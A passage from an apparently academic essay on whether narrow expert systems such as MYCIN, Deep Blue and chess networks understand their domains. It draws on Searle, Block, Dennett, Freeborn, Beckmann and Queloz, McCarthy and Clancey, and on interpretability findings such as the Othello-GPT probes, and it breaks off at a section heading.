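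The robot reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, holds that symbols get their meaning through a system's causal relations to the things they apply to. The room lacks these relations, but a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle first observes that this reply concedes part of his case, because it implies that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, so he is still matching shapes and understands no more than before.

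### Deep Blue and Watson

Searle applied the argument to chess in The New York Review of Books in 1999, in a review of a book by Kurzweil that discussed Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. In his "Chess Room", a man who doesn't know chess receives symbols that stand for positions, though he doesn't know that they do. He follows a rule book and passes back symbols that stand for moves. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside think he is a fine player. But he understands nothing about chess, and Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand it just by running a program either.

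According to Searle, Kasparov was consciously studying the board and planning his strategy, while nothing like this happened inside Deep Blue. The machine's symbols could equally have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He thought Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers, and he compared Deep Blue's win to a pocket calculator beating a mathematician. He was willing to call Deep Blue more intelligent than Kasparov at chess in an "observer-relative" sense, meaning that it produces better results for the people who use it, but he thought it had no intelligence in the psychological sense. So someone who says Deep Blue understands chess, meaning only that it finds excellent moves, does not disagree with him.

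Kurzweil objected that a person could never carry out a program complex enough to hold a convincing conversation. Nor could a person carry out Deep Blue's program. Examining one position a minute without rest, a person would need about 68,000 years to get through the 36 billion positions that the machine could search for a single move. Searle replied that he had never supposed anyone could carry out such a program. His example is meant to show that if no single step produces understanding, billions of steps don't either. Supporters of the systems reply doubt this, and we have little experience of billions of steps to guide our intuitions.

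Searle's verdict would be the same for a neural network as for Deep Blue. AlphaZero's network works by multiplying and adding numbers, and a person with enough paper and time could do the same calculations. Searle noted in 1999 that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

Kasparov also denied that Deep Blue understood chess, but because of how it found its moves. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he recalled a game from an earlier match in which the machine gave up a pawn for no immediate return. Computers usually played to win or keep material, and he felt that he was facing a new kind of intelligence. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every possible move as far as winning the pawn back six moves later. He would have judged differently if it had weighed the position as a grandmaster does, whereas Searle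 would still have denied that it understood chess.

Searle returned to the argument in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson had no way to get from symbols to what they mean. According to the article's headline, Watson did not know it had won. Warthen quotes the article at length in *Just FYI*.

Watson also made a mistake that seemed to support him. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both human players answered Chicago, and Watson answered Toronto. MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) reports that the program gathered thousands of candidate answers by several search methods and then compared their merits. The New Atlantis (2011) explains that no word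 in the clue or the category was strongly and specifically associated with Chicago, and adds that anyone who knew about Toronto's airports would also know that Toronto is not in the United States.

The mistake is good evidence that Watson did not connect facts about cities in the way its human opponents did. It has no bearing on the Chinese Room argument, since Searle would have said that Watson understood nothing even if it had answered Chicago. Engineers might be able to prevent such mistakes, but Searle would deny that any change to the program could make Watson understand.

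### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that intelligence depends on how a system gets from a question to an answer. He opposes the view that intelligence, in the broad sense of having thought or reason, is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his judgement, no more intelligence than a toaster.

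The machine's programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and so much time. They keep only those in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

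Someone exposed LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, by asking about a time it had not stored. No conversation within the hour could expose Block's machine. It would handle a surprising question or a trick as well as a person would, because its list already includes that question and a sensible reply. If the machine is not intelligent, then intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and a purely behavioural test cannot be enough.

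Block also gives a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply onto the first board, and so on. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose the other. This even score is no evidence that Jones can play chess, although it would normally be impressive against two grandmasters.

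Block's argument does not apply to every machine that people have designed. He says that if programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but think by quite different methods, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He concludes only that very simple retrieval from an enormous memory doesn't count as intelligence. Such retrieval describes an endgame tablebase well, but not MYCIN, Deep Blue or AlphaZero.

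Block's machine is also physically hopeless. He considers an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

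This reply succeeds against a definition, but the objection is still useful for finding out what a real program is doing. If a program of ordinary size held sensible conversations for an hour, whatever anyone asked, we would know it was not working from a complete list, because the list could not fit inside it. Chess also has too many positions to store. Good behaviour over a large enough range, together with a limit on memory, is therefore evidence about what happens inside a program.

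Dennett proposed building this limit into the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in searching. Block answered that adding a condition on how the system works inside concedes his main point. He also questioned whether people would meet the condition, since our own methods may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful.

A smaller version of the machine is a more realistic worry. Block suggests that a limited store of conversations might do as well as most people if it also had tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. People who set out to test it were rarely fooled for long, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room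 so that she could talk to it in private. Chess has too many positions for a complete list of answers, but a program could still rely on a large collection of partial memories and shortcuts.

Unlike Searle, Block thinks that a system that only manipulates symbols can be intelligent, provided that its internal states cause one another much as our mental states do. He can therefore deny that his own machine is intelligent without saying the same of every computer program.

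### Symbols that connect to nothing

Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would look up one unknown word and find only other unknown words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this comparison in 1990 to explain what he called the symbol grounding problem. Definitions can carry meaning from one symbol to another only if some symbols already connect to things by means other than definitions.

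Harnad's remedy resembles the robot reply. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he argues for a "Total Turing Test", which requires a system to do everything we can do with objects as well as with words. Such a system would ground its symbols in its capacity to pick out the things they refer to. Harnad thinks this test escapes Searle's argument because the man inside the robot receives symbols only after the camera has turned light into them, so he is not doing everything the robot does. But he does not think that passing this test, or any test of this kind, could guarantee a mind.

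The problem is serious for MYCIN. Physicians told it where a culture came from, and if its programmers had replaced the answer "blood" with an arbitrary code throughout, it would have reached the same conclusions with the same certainty factors. It could not detect a mislabelled sample. Physicians connected its symbols to bacteria and patients when they supplied its rules and answered its questions. A program that reads X-rays has a more direct connection, because the patient's lungs affect the pixels it receives. But it may contain no other information about the disease it names, such as that the disease causes a fever or makes breathing difficult.

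Chess is different because the rules define its objects. A bishop can be a piece of carved wood, a bottle top or a letter on a screen. It is a bishop because it starts on certain squares, and moves and captures diagonally. A program that represents all these rules is not missing some further object that the word "bishop" refers to.

This weakens Searle's remark that Deep Blue's symbols could have stood for dance steps. They could have done so only if the dance had 64 places, two sides taking turns, and steps that matched every legal move, which would make it chess in another form. The man in the Chess Room might also work out these relations by studying his rule book. He would then know how to play, and would lack only the usual names of the pieces. But he could never learn what a hamburger is by studying the rules in the Chinese Room.

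The grounding problem therefore gives little reason to deny that a chess program could understand positions, but this does not show that any program does. A program might choose good moves by relying on patterns that usually accompany them, without representing the relations that make a piece a bishop. Chess as a human activity also involves more than its rules. Searle points out that people built the game around human abilities and limitations, and the rules do not explain why anyone would want to win.

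### Nothing at stake

The American philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding ordinary language depends partly on caring about things. In Schank's story about the hamburger, for example, readers know why the man storms out because they know what it is like to feel cheated or insulted. A program can store the rule that customers with burned food often leave without paying, but it doesn't care about losing a meal or being insulted.

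This applies to expert systems only if understanding a subject includes grasping what matters in it, and if things can matter only to someone for whom they can go well or badly. A physician who chooses the wrong antibiotic may lose a patient and has to live with the mistake, but nothing went badly for MYCIN when its advice was wrong. Likewise, Kasparov cared about losing to Deep Blue, but the result made no difference to the machine.

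Winning and losing were neither good nor bad for AlphaZero, even though the results of its games changed its network during training. Its designers could have reversed the scores for winning and losing, and the same procedure would have trained it to lose. After training, its weights no longer changed, whatever the result of a game.

It is harder to show that this lack of concern prevents understanding. A grandmaster who no longer cares about chess can still see why a sacrifice works. Haugeland's supporters can reply that she cared about the game when she learned it and still cares about many other things. Her earlier concern may explain how she came to understand chess, but neither point shows that her present understanding consists in caring. The argument is more convincing for stories and medicine, where part of the subject is what people have to gain or lose.

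In later work, Haugeland used chess to describe a different kind of commitment. Chess players not only follow the rules but insist on them. If a bishop moved like a knight, they would object that this was no longer chess. A chess program can also reject an illegal move, because a programmer wrote that check into it. Haugeland would say that the program does not care whether the game remains chess, but its rejection of the move looks the same from the outside as a player's.

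### Which arguments experiments can test

Searle's argument would apply to any computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument's target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by what it is made of. If the argument is right, then a tablebase, AlphaZero and any future program that could do everything a person can all understand nothing. In 1999 Searle was willing to assume that all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power would come true, because he considered them irrelevant. If researchers found an accurate model of the board inside a chess network, he could say that the model was just more symbols.

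Haugeland's argument is slightly less general, since it might not apply to a machine for which things could go well or badly. There is no agreed test, however, for whether anything matters to a machine, and a better explanation of how AlphaZero chooses its moves would not provide one. Someone who accepts either argument can deny that chess programs understand chess without examining any particular program. But neither argument helps a player decide which of two programs to trust in an unfamiliar position.

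Block's and Harnad's arguments depend on facts about the particular system. Researchers can check whether a program has stored its answers and whether it still does well on new positions. They can also move a bishop and see whether the network's internal activity changes to match the squares it now attacks.

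## The view that expert systems understand their own domain

People who play against a chess engine usually predict its moves as they would a person's, without knowing anything about its code or processor. If they attack its queen, they expect it to move the queen, defend it or make a stronger move elsewhere. Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's critics, built a theory of the mind on this observation. Later philosophers have added requirements about what happens inside a program, and argue that a program meeting these requirements can understand one domain and nothing else.

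### Dennett and the chess computer

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we would apply the laws of physics to the state of every component. From the design stance, we would assume the machine works as its designers intended and follow its program step by step. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent that knows the rules and the position and wants to win, and we ask what such an agent ought to do. Only the intentional stance is practical against a strong program, even for the people who wrote it. Dennett came to hold that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

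Some critics thought this reduced beliefs to a convenient fiction. Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991). *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes his test, under which a pattern in data is real if a description of it is shorter than a complete list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. Suppose a program can win a piece for nothing in 1,000 positions and does so in 990. "It takes free pieces", with a list of the ten exceptions, is much shorter than a list of 1,000 moves, and it also lets us predict what the program will do in the next such position.

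A real pattern in a program's play may tell us little about how it works internally. Dennett mentions a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's moves, although no line of its code contained anything of the kind. The intentional stance also works perfectly on an endgame tablebase, which always plays for the quickest win. To say that AlphaZero understands endgames and a tablebase doesn't, we need to know more than how well the stance predicts their moves.

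Dennett's later work, including *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), gives the affirmative view only partial support. In it he wrote about "competence without comprehension". In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Alan Turing realised that a machine could do the same work, without knowing what arithmetic was, if the steps were simple enough. The phrase seems to favour sceptics about Deep Blue, since it separates playing well from understanding, but Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together. He rejected Searle's idea that a program must lack some further ingredient, but he would not have inferred from Deep Blue's results that it comprehended chess.

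### McDermott's defence of Deep Blue

After Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, many people denied that the machine was intelligent. Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, an email discussion among humanities scholars, includes the claim that Deep Blue is less intelligent than the stupidest person because it reacts and doesn't think. The discussion also quotes Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, as saying that there was "no psychology at work" in it. A contributor replied that one might as well deny that the Wright brothers flew because their aeroplane was not much like a bird.

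In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997), a computer scientist at Yale, agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent in the ordinary sense, since it could not even discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the usual argument that it only searched blindly through millions of moves. If scientists ever explain how people think, he argued, their explanation will also reduce thinking to blind steps, because any intelligent step left in it would still need explaining.

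Grandmasters who say they simply saw the right move are reporting the result of a brain process they cannot observe, so their experience is poor evidence that the process is unlike a search. McDermott thought Deep Blue was a little bit intelligent because it knew a great deal about a very small area.

His argument removes one reason for denying that Deep Blue understood chess, but doesn't show that it did. The comparison with flight works because everyone agrees that anything that stays in the air under its own power is flying, whatever its wings do, while people disagree about whether anything that plays chess well understands it. Anyone who credits Deep Blue with understanding has to say which blind steps add up to understanding, because a tablebase also works by blind steps.

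### Freeborn's criteria

The philosopher David Freeborn tries to identify these steps. He adopts Dennett's test for real patterns, but requires the system itself to have captured the pattern in an internal model. He asks whether a system understands a particular property of its target, which is an easier question to answer than whether it understands chess.

In some chess endgames, a pawn races the opposing king to the promotion square. In one example, White has a pawn on h5 and a king too far away to help, Black has only a king, and it is White's move. The pawn needs three moves to reach h8 and become a queen. If the black king is on e5, it can also reach h8 in three moves, so it captures the new queen at once. From d5 the king needs four moves and arrives too late. In general, Black catches the pawn if the king can reach the promotion square in no more moves than the pawn.

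On Freeborn's account, a chess network understands this property only if it contains an adequate model of it. Some of the network's internal states would have to correspond to the two distances, or to other quantities that determine who wins the race. An adequate model is one that is good enough for its purpose, so it can simplify and can leave out what a pawn looks like or why anyone would want a queen.

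The model must also track the property without memorising it. A table of results for pawns on the third to seventh ranks would need an entry for each of 40 pawn squares and 63 king squares, or about 2,500 entries, while the comparison of distances fits in one sentence. Freeborn suggests testing for memorisation by changing things that should make no difference. In the pawn race, a tester could reflect the board from left to right, which puts the pawn on a5 and the black king on d5. If v(x) is the network's verdict on a position x, and m(x) is the mirror image of x, the network should satisfy

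v(x) ≈ v(m(x)).

AlphaZero's designers did not build this symmetry into its network, so it could pass the test only through what it had learned.

Freeborn calls the stable links between the model and the target bridge principles. They make it a model of chess rather than just a mathematical object. In a chess network, one fixed procedure turns the board into numbers and another turns the output into a move. Both procedures must be in place before anyone uses the system, must run automatically, and must be part of its normal operation. The system that understands is therefore usually the whole working system, which for AlphaZero would include the tree search. MYCIN was linked to the infection through a physician, so in its case the system might have to include the physician.

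Finally, the system must use its model to make reliable predictions. Researchers can train a separate program to read the king's distance from a network's internal activity, but success would show only that the activity contains this information. They also need to alter the activity and see whether the network's output changes, as others have done when studying look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero.

By these criteria, Deep Blue has a good claim to understand many properties of chess positions. Its search followed the rules exactly, so the tree of moves it examined had the same structure as that part of the game. A tablebase has no such claim, because it is the extreme case of memorisation. Freeborn describes his account as deliberately thin. It requires neither consciousness nor the ability to explain, and he leaves a stronger kind of understanding, which would include the effects of interventions,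 for later work. He compares the thin kind to the understanding of a physicist who catches a ball without solving any equations.

### Real but fractured understanding

In one worked case, on the orbit of Mars, Freeborn trained two systems on observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe, including twelve occasions when Mars stood opposite the Sun in the sky. The baseline system learned a curve relating dates to positions in the sky. It reproduced the recorded positions, filled in the dates between them and captured regularities such as the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. But it contained nothing that corresponded to an orbit, so getting the orbit's shape from it required another model.

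The other system predicted the same positions by placing Earth and Mars on their orbits and calculating the direction from one to the other. Its training estimated the numbers that describe Mars's orbit, including its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and higher for a longer ellipse. The resulting eccentricity of 0.096 and period of 687.05 days were close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687 days. Freeborn had built in the assumptions that Mars moves on an ellipse and that its speed changes according to Kepler's law. He accepts that the system may owe much of its understanding to these assumptions. AlphaZero had similar help, since its designers gave it the rules of chess.

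The baseline system illustrates what Freeborn calls the fractured understanding hypothesis. He thinks neural networks often capture real regularities, but usually as a patchwork of mechanisms that each work in some cases, and in terms that don't match the domain's natural variables. He cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. The network worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

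A chess network could have the same weakness if it judged pawn races by one mechanism on the left of the board and another on the right. Success with pawns on the h-file would then be no evidence about pawns on the a-file. If it instead compared distances the same way everywhere, success on one side would be a reason to expect success on the other.

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchworks. Large networks are flexible enough to contain them. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it often produces a patchwork before a general rule. Once a patchwork makes few errors, further training changes it little. Extra pressure towards simplicity can help a network learn a general rule instead. The network that learned modular addition had a penalty on large weights during training, and without one such networks go on memorising.

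The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't predict how many pieces a given system will have or where the boundaries between them will be, and none of the worked cases is a chess network. Freeborn also thinks that much human understanding is piecemeal, including the skills people use to walk or play chess. If he is right, fractures are a reason to be careful about where a system's understanding ends, but they don't distinguish its understanding from ours.

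### Concepts, facts and principles

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz, who later proposed the polyphonic account, divide understanding into three tiers in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Conceptual understanding means connecting the different appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and, in some systems, keeping those facts up to date. Principled understanding means having a compact procedure that unifies many facts, such as the one for modular addition.

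Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and that was strongest only for that bridge. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore influenced the model's output rather than merely accompanying mentions of the bridge.

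Beckmann and Queloz use a narrow system, Othello-GPT, as their example for facts that change. In the board game Othello, players trap lines of enemy discs between their own and flip them to their own colour, so one move can change many squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Its predicted moves were almost always legal, even in games that began with an opening they had excluded from its training. About a quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

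Li's group then trained small programs, known as probes, to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. Simple probes that looked for black and white discs did poorly, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with simple probes that looked for "mine" and "yours". Both groups also altered the internal record of a disc, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

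A sceptic might answer that a suitable program could find jet streams in a climate model's data, yet nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form, that the arrangement of its internal directions resembles the board's grid, and that its predictions depend on this record. The last point is the strongest because it shows that the network uses the record, although near the end of a game it seems to rely less on the board and more on simpler rules of thumb. The resemblance to the grid is the weakest point, since Li's group found traces of it even in a control test on random data.

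Conceptual understanding applies to chess networks in a more limited form than to language models. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, and this can involve different pieces on hundreds of combinations of squares. An internal state that responded to all pins and nothing else, and that affected the choice of move, would pass the tests used for the bridge. But it would have no connection to pictures or words, because a chess network receives every position in the same format.

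Chess requires little knowledge of facts about the world, and AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board as Othello-GPT does. A medical program, by contrast, needs facts about which organisms cause which infections. MYCIN had many of these, but its programmers had written them in. Principled understanding carries over to chess most easily, because one network can apply a compact rule to pawn races just as another applies one to sums.

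### The argument from trust

Queloz and Beckmann argue that we cannot avoid asking what a program understands, because people have to decide when to trust it. They imagine a doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from an AI model. She needs to know whether the model's pattern-matching is the kind that deserves trust. A critic who told her that the model only matches patterns and doesn't understand anything wouldn't help her, because that description would be equally true if the diagnosis were absurd.

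The doctor might next check the program's record, but past scores are a poor guide to an unusual patient, so she asks how the program reached its answer. She might ask whether the answer would change if the causes of the disease changed, whether the program copes with variations that should make no difference, or whether its diagnosis fits what it predicts about complications and treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. Even if the doctor avoids the word "understanding", she still needs to distinguish understanding a disease from merely repeating medical language. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument.

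Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt describing a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. This was sensible because the findings point to preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that can affect sight. The researchers traced the answer through an internal representation of preeclampsia. When they suppressed it, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts. The original answer therefore depended on identifying a disease, not just on words that often occur together. This gives some reason to trust the model in similar cases, but one prompt is little evidence about its medical knowledge in general.

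The argument applies to narrow systems too. A physician could check each rule behind MYCIN's advice. A program that recommended gentamicin because patients on a certain ward usually received it might have matched MYCIN on old records and then failed at another hospital.

However, trust does not always depend on understanding. A player can trust an endgame tablebase completely because it covers every case in its range, whether or not it understands anything. The doctor's problem arises because no one has tested the program on her patient or on every patient like him. The argument shows that calling every program a mere pattern-matcher hides a difference people need to know about, but it doesn't show that the more trustworthy programs have minds. Searle could accept the whole argument and still deny that those programs understand anything in his sense.

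### Why "polyphonic" and not "fractured"

Queloz and Beckmann agree with Freeborn that a network's success may come from many mechanisms of uneven quality. They object to the word "fractured" because it suggests the system has lost a unity it ought to have. They prefer "polyphonic", a musical term for having several independent voices, because a combination of mechanisms can work better than any one of them. Rules of thumb save effort, and several rough estimates can combine to give an exact answer, as they did when Claude added 36 and 59.

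Mechanisms can also replace each other. GPT-2 can supply "Mary" to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. If researchers disable one component that supplies the name, later components compensate. In another experiment, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, discouraging the search from reusing connections. They found several sufficient sets with little overlap.

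Researchers can therefore misjudge what a system understands even when they look inside it. Suppose they find a mechanism in a chess network that compares distances in pawn races, but it is inactive in some races the network evaluates correctly. They might conclude that the network is guessing in those races, but another sound mechanism may have produced the answers. Or they might find a crude rule, such as "a king near the pawn usually catches it", and conclude that the network doesn't understand pawn races. But the network may combine that rule with another mechanism that makes it precise.

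The two words differ partly in emphasis, but they also imply different results when something goes wrong. If mechanisms can compensate for each other, disabling one should make little difference. If each works only in its own region, the network should fail suddenly when a position falls between regions. One network could show both patterns in different parts of chess. Most of the evidence for polyphony comes from language models, and Queloz and Beckmann suggest that learning a variety of tasks encourages it, so a network trained only on chess might have less of it.

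### Thermostats and calculators

Searle thought that any theory of the mind had to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. His objection also applies to these accounts of understanding. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip tracks the temperature, has a stable link to the room, is unaffected by irrelevant changes such as new furniture, and controls what the device does. If these features were enough for understanding, the thermostat would understand something about the temperature.

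Freeborn could reply that a thermostat's strip measures the temperature but doesn't predict anything from a model of the room. This answer is reasonable for a thermostat but not for a calculator. A calculator's circuits represent numbers and apply one general procedure for adding them, so it gives the right total for sums nobody has entered before. If the network that learned modular addition understands sums, it is hard to see why a calculator doesn't. The network learned its procedure and engineers designed the calculator's, but the criteria don't include learning.

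Applying the criteria to the simplest and the strongest systems gives roughly the following results.

| System | What it tracks | How it gets its answer | Does it meet the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Whether the room is too cold | A strip that bends with the temperature | Barely, if measuring counts as predicting |
| Calculator | The total of two numbers | A general procedure | Yes, for sums |
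| Endgame tablebase | The result of a position | A stored entry | No, because it memorises |
| Deep Blue | The consequences of a move | Search that follows the rules | Yes, as far as it searches |
| Chess network | The likely result and the best move | Learned mechanisms | Depends on what those mechanisms are |

The usual reply is that understanding comes in degrees. Dennett made this point with a simple thermostat. The same device could control the water level in a tank instead of the heat in a room, so very little ties its states to temperature in particular. As engineers add sensors and ways to respond, the device would fit fewer other uses, but there is no exact point at which it begins to represent its surroundings. A chess engine is far along this scale because its states fit hardly anything except chess. Freeborn measures degrees of understanding by how much a model compresses and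 how many irrelevant changes leave its predictions intact. By his standard, Kepler understood the planets better than Brahe did, and Newton understood them better than Kepler.

Treating understanding as a matter of degree makes the thermostat a less embarrassing case, because crediting it with a trace of understanding is a smaller claim than crediting it with a mind. This will not persuade Searle, who would say that a thermostat has no understanding at all. Degrees also let us rank two programs without agreeing on the minimum that counts as understanding, but they don't give a single ranking, because the more reliable performer may not have the deeper understanding. A student who sometimes forgets to carry adds less reliably than a calculator but may have a better idea of what addition is for.

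The student knows, for instance, that three apples and five apples make eight apples, but that mixing water at 20 degrees with water at 30 degrees doesn't make water at 50 degrees. The calculator returns 50 for 20 plus 30 whether the numbers are counts or temperatures, and it can't determine whether they should be added.

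## The view that understanding requires reasoning beyond one domain

Critics of narrow expert systems accept that a program can have expert skill in one domain, but argue that understanding the domain also takes knowledge from outside it. For example, recognising that two temperatures shouldn't be added takes knowledge of temperature as well as arithmetic. These critics think most real problems are like this.

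People who hold this view distinguish domain-specific problem solving from general reasoning. A domain-specific system finds good answers within a fixed set of situations, actions and goals that its designers supplied. MYCIN, for example, chose among listed antibiotics based on listed findings. General reasoning means working out what matters in a new situation and drawing on knowledge from any domain to deal with it. A physician reasons this way when she discovers that a patient's tablets aren't working because he has been sharing them with his brother.

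### What MYCIN left out

The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, applied the argument to MYCIN by examining its ontology, meaning the set of things its variables could stand for. The ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN asked many questions about the current patient, but it had no variable that could stand for different patients, so it never compared two patients' infections. This would have made it hard to modify the program to learn from its own cases.

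McCarthy gives the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before that. A physician knows that the diarrhoea needs treatment too, because she can see that the patient is losing fluid while the antibiotic works, and that the fluid loss will kill him first.

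Cholera is a slightly unfair test, since MYCIN's rules were for meningitis and blood infections, but McCarthy's complaint was partly that the program gave advice anyway. He called such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually can't recognise their own limits. MYCIN did reject the names of bacteria it had no record of, replying "unrecognized response", but it couldn't detect that its rules didn't fit a case described in familiar words.

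Another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, explains why a few extra rules would not solve the problem. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A rule in a program like MYCIN holds a fact only as part of one procedure. The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules had considered what each treatment does to a patient, but the program could not answer the question "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?"

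In the discussion recorded at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy said that the chess programs of the time were useful even though they had no common sense. He was unsure about MYCIN, because the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. Good treatment keeps the patient alive, and patients can die for reasons that have nothing to do with the choice of antibiotic, whereas a good chess move depends only on the position and the rules. This difference supports McCarthy's caution, and it makes the argument that a narrow program must be missing part of its subject much stronger for medicine than for chess.

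### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls wondering how MYCIN could understand the rule, and how it could be reasoning if it didn't.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) explains the reason for a rule that advises against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. The rule omits these steps and goes straight from the child's age to the advice. The omission usually does no harm, because the steps are the same for every child.

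Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that is likely to be fatal, and tetracycline is the only drug likely to cure it. A physician who knows the reason for the rule can weigh stained teeth against death and prescribe the drug. As Clancey puts it, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." MYCIN would exclude tetracycline because the child was under eight. Its rules contained nothing about teeth, so it could not compare the harm of staining them with the harm from the infection.

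Physicians do meet such cases. Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can kill a child quickly, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends doxycycline, a tetracycline, for patients of any age. Doxycycline also seems less harmful to teeth than other tetracyclines. Todd and colleagues (2015), in *No Visible Dental Staining in Children Treated with Doxycycline for Suspected Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever*, examined 58 children who had taken it before the age of eight and found no staining. A person has to know why the rule against giving tetracyclines to young children exists, not just the rule itself, to see why this finding matters.

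Clancey's other example requires knowledge further from medicine. *Coccidioides* is a fungus that lives in the soil of California's San Joaquin Valley and can cause meningitis. Some years before he wrote, cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not travelled to the valley. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms to them. A human expert could make sense of these cases by recognizing that wind, like travel to the valley, can expose people to the fungus, but MYCIN's rules could not produce this explanation.

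Physicians don't always know the reasons for their rules either. Clancey found that when he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to a bacterial infection by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose, an explanation that research had already discredited. So on an ordinary case, a physician may know no more than MYCIN did about why a rule holds. But when a case seems not to fit, she can look for the reason, and she has a great deal of other knowledge to draw on. MYCIN's rules left out even very basic connections, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

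Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, point out that MYCIN relied on the user to suspect meningitis in the first place. Their new program, designed for teaching medical students, had a hierarchy of diseases and could consider other causes of headache and fever. One of its rules raised the possibility of meningitis when a patient had both a headache and a stiff neck. The program contained more of a physician's knowledge than MYCIN did, but people still had to supply it.

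### Whether compiled knowledge is enough

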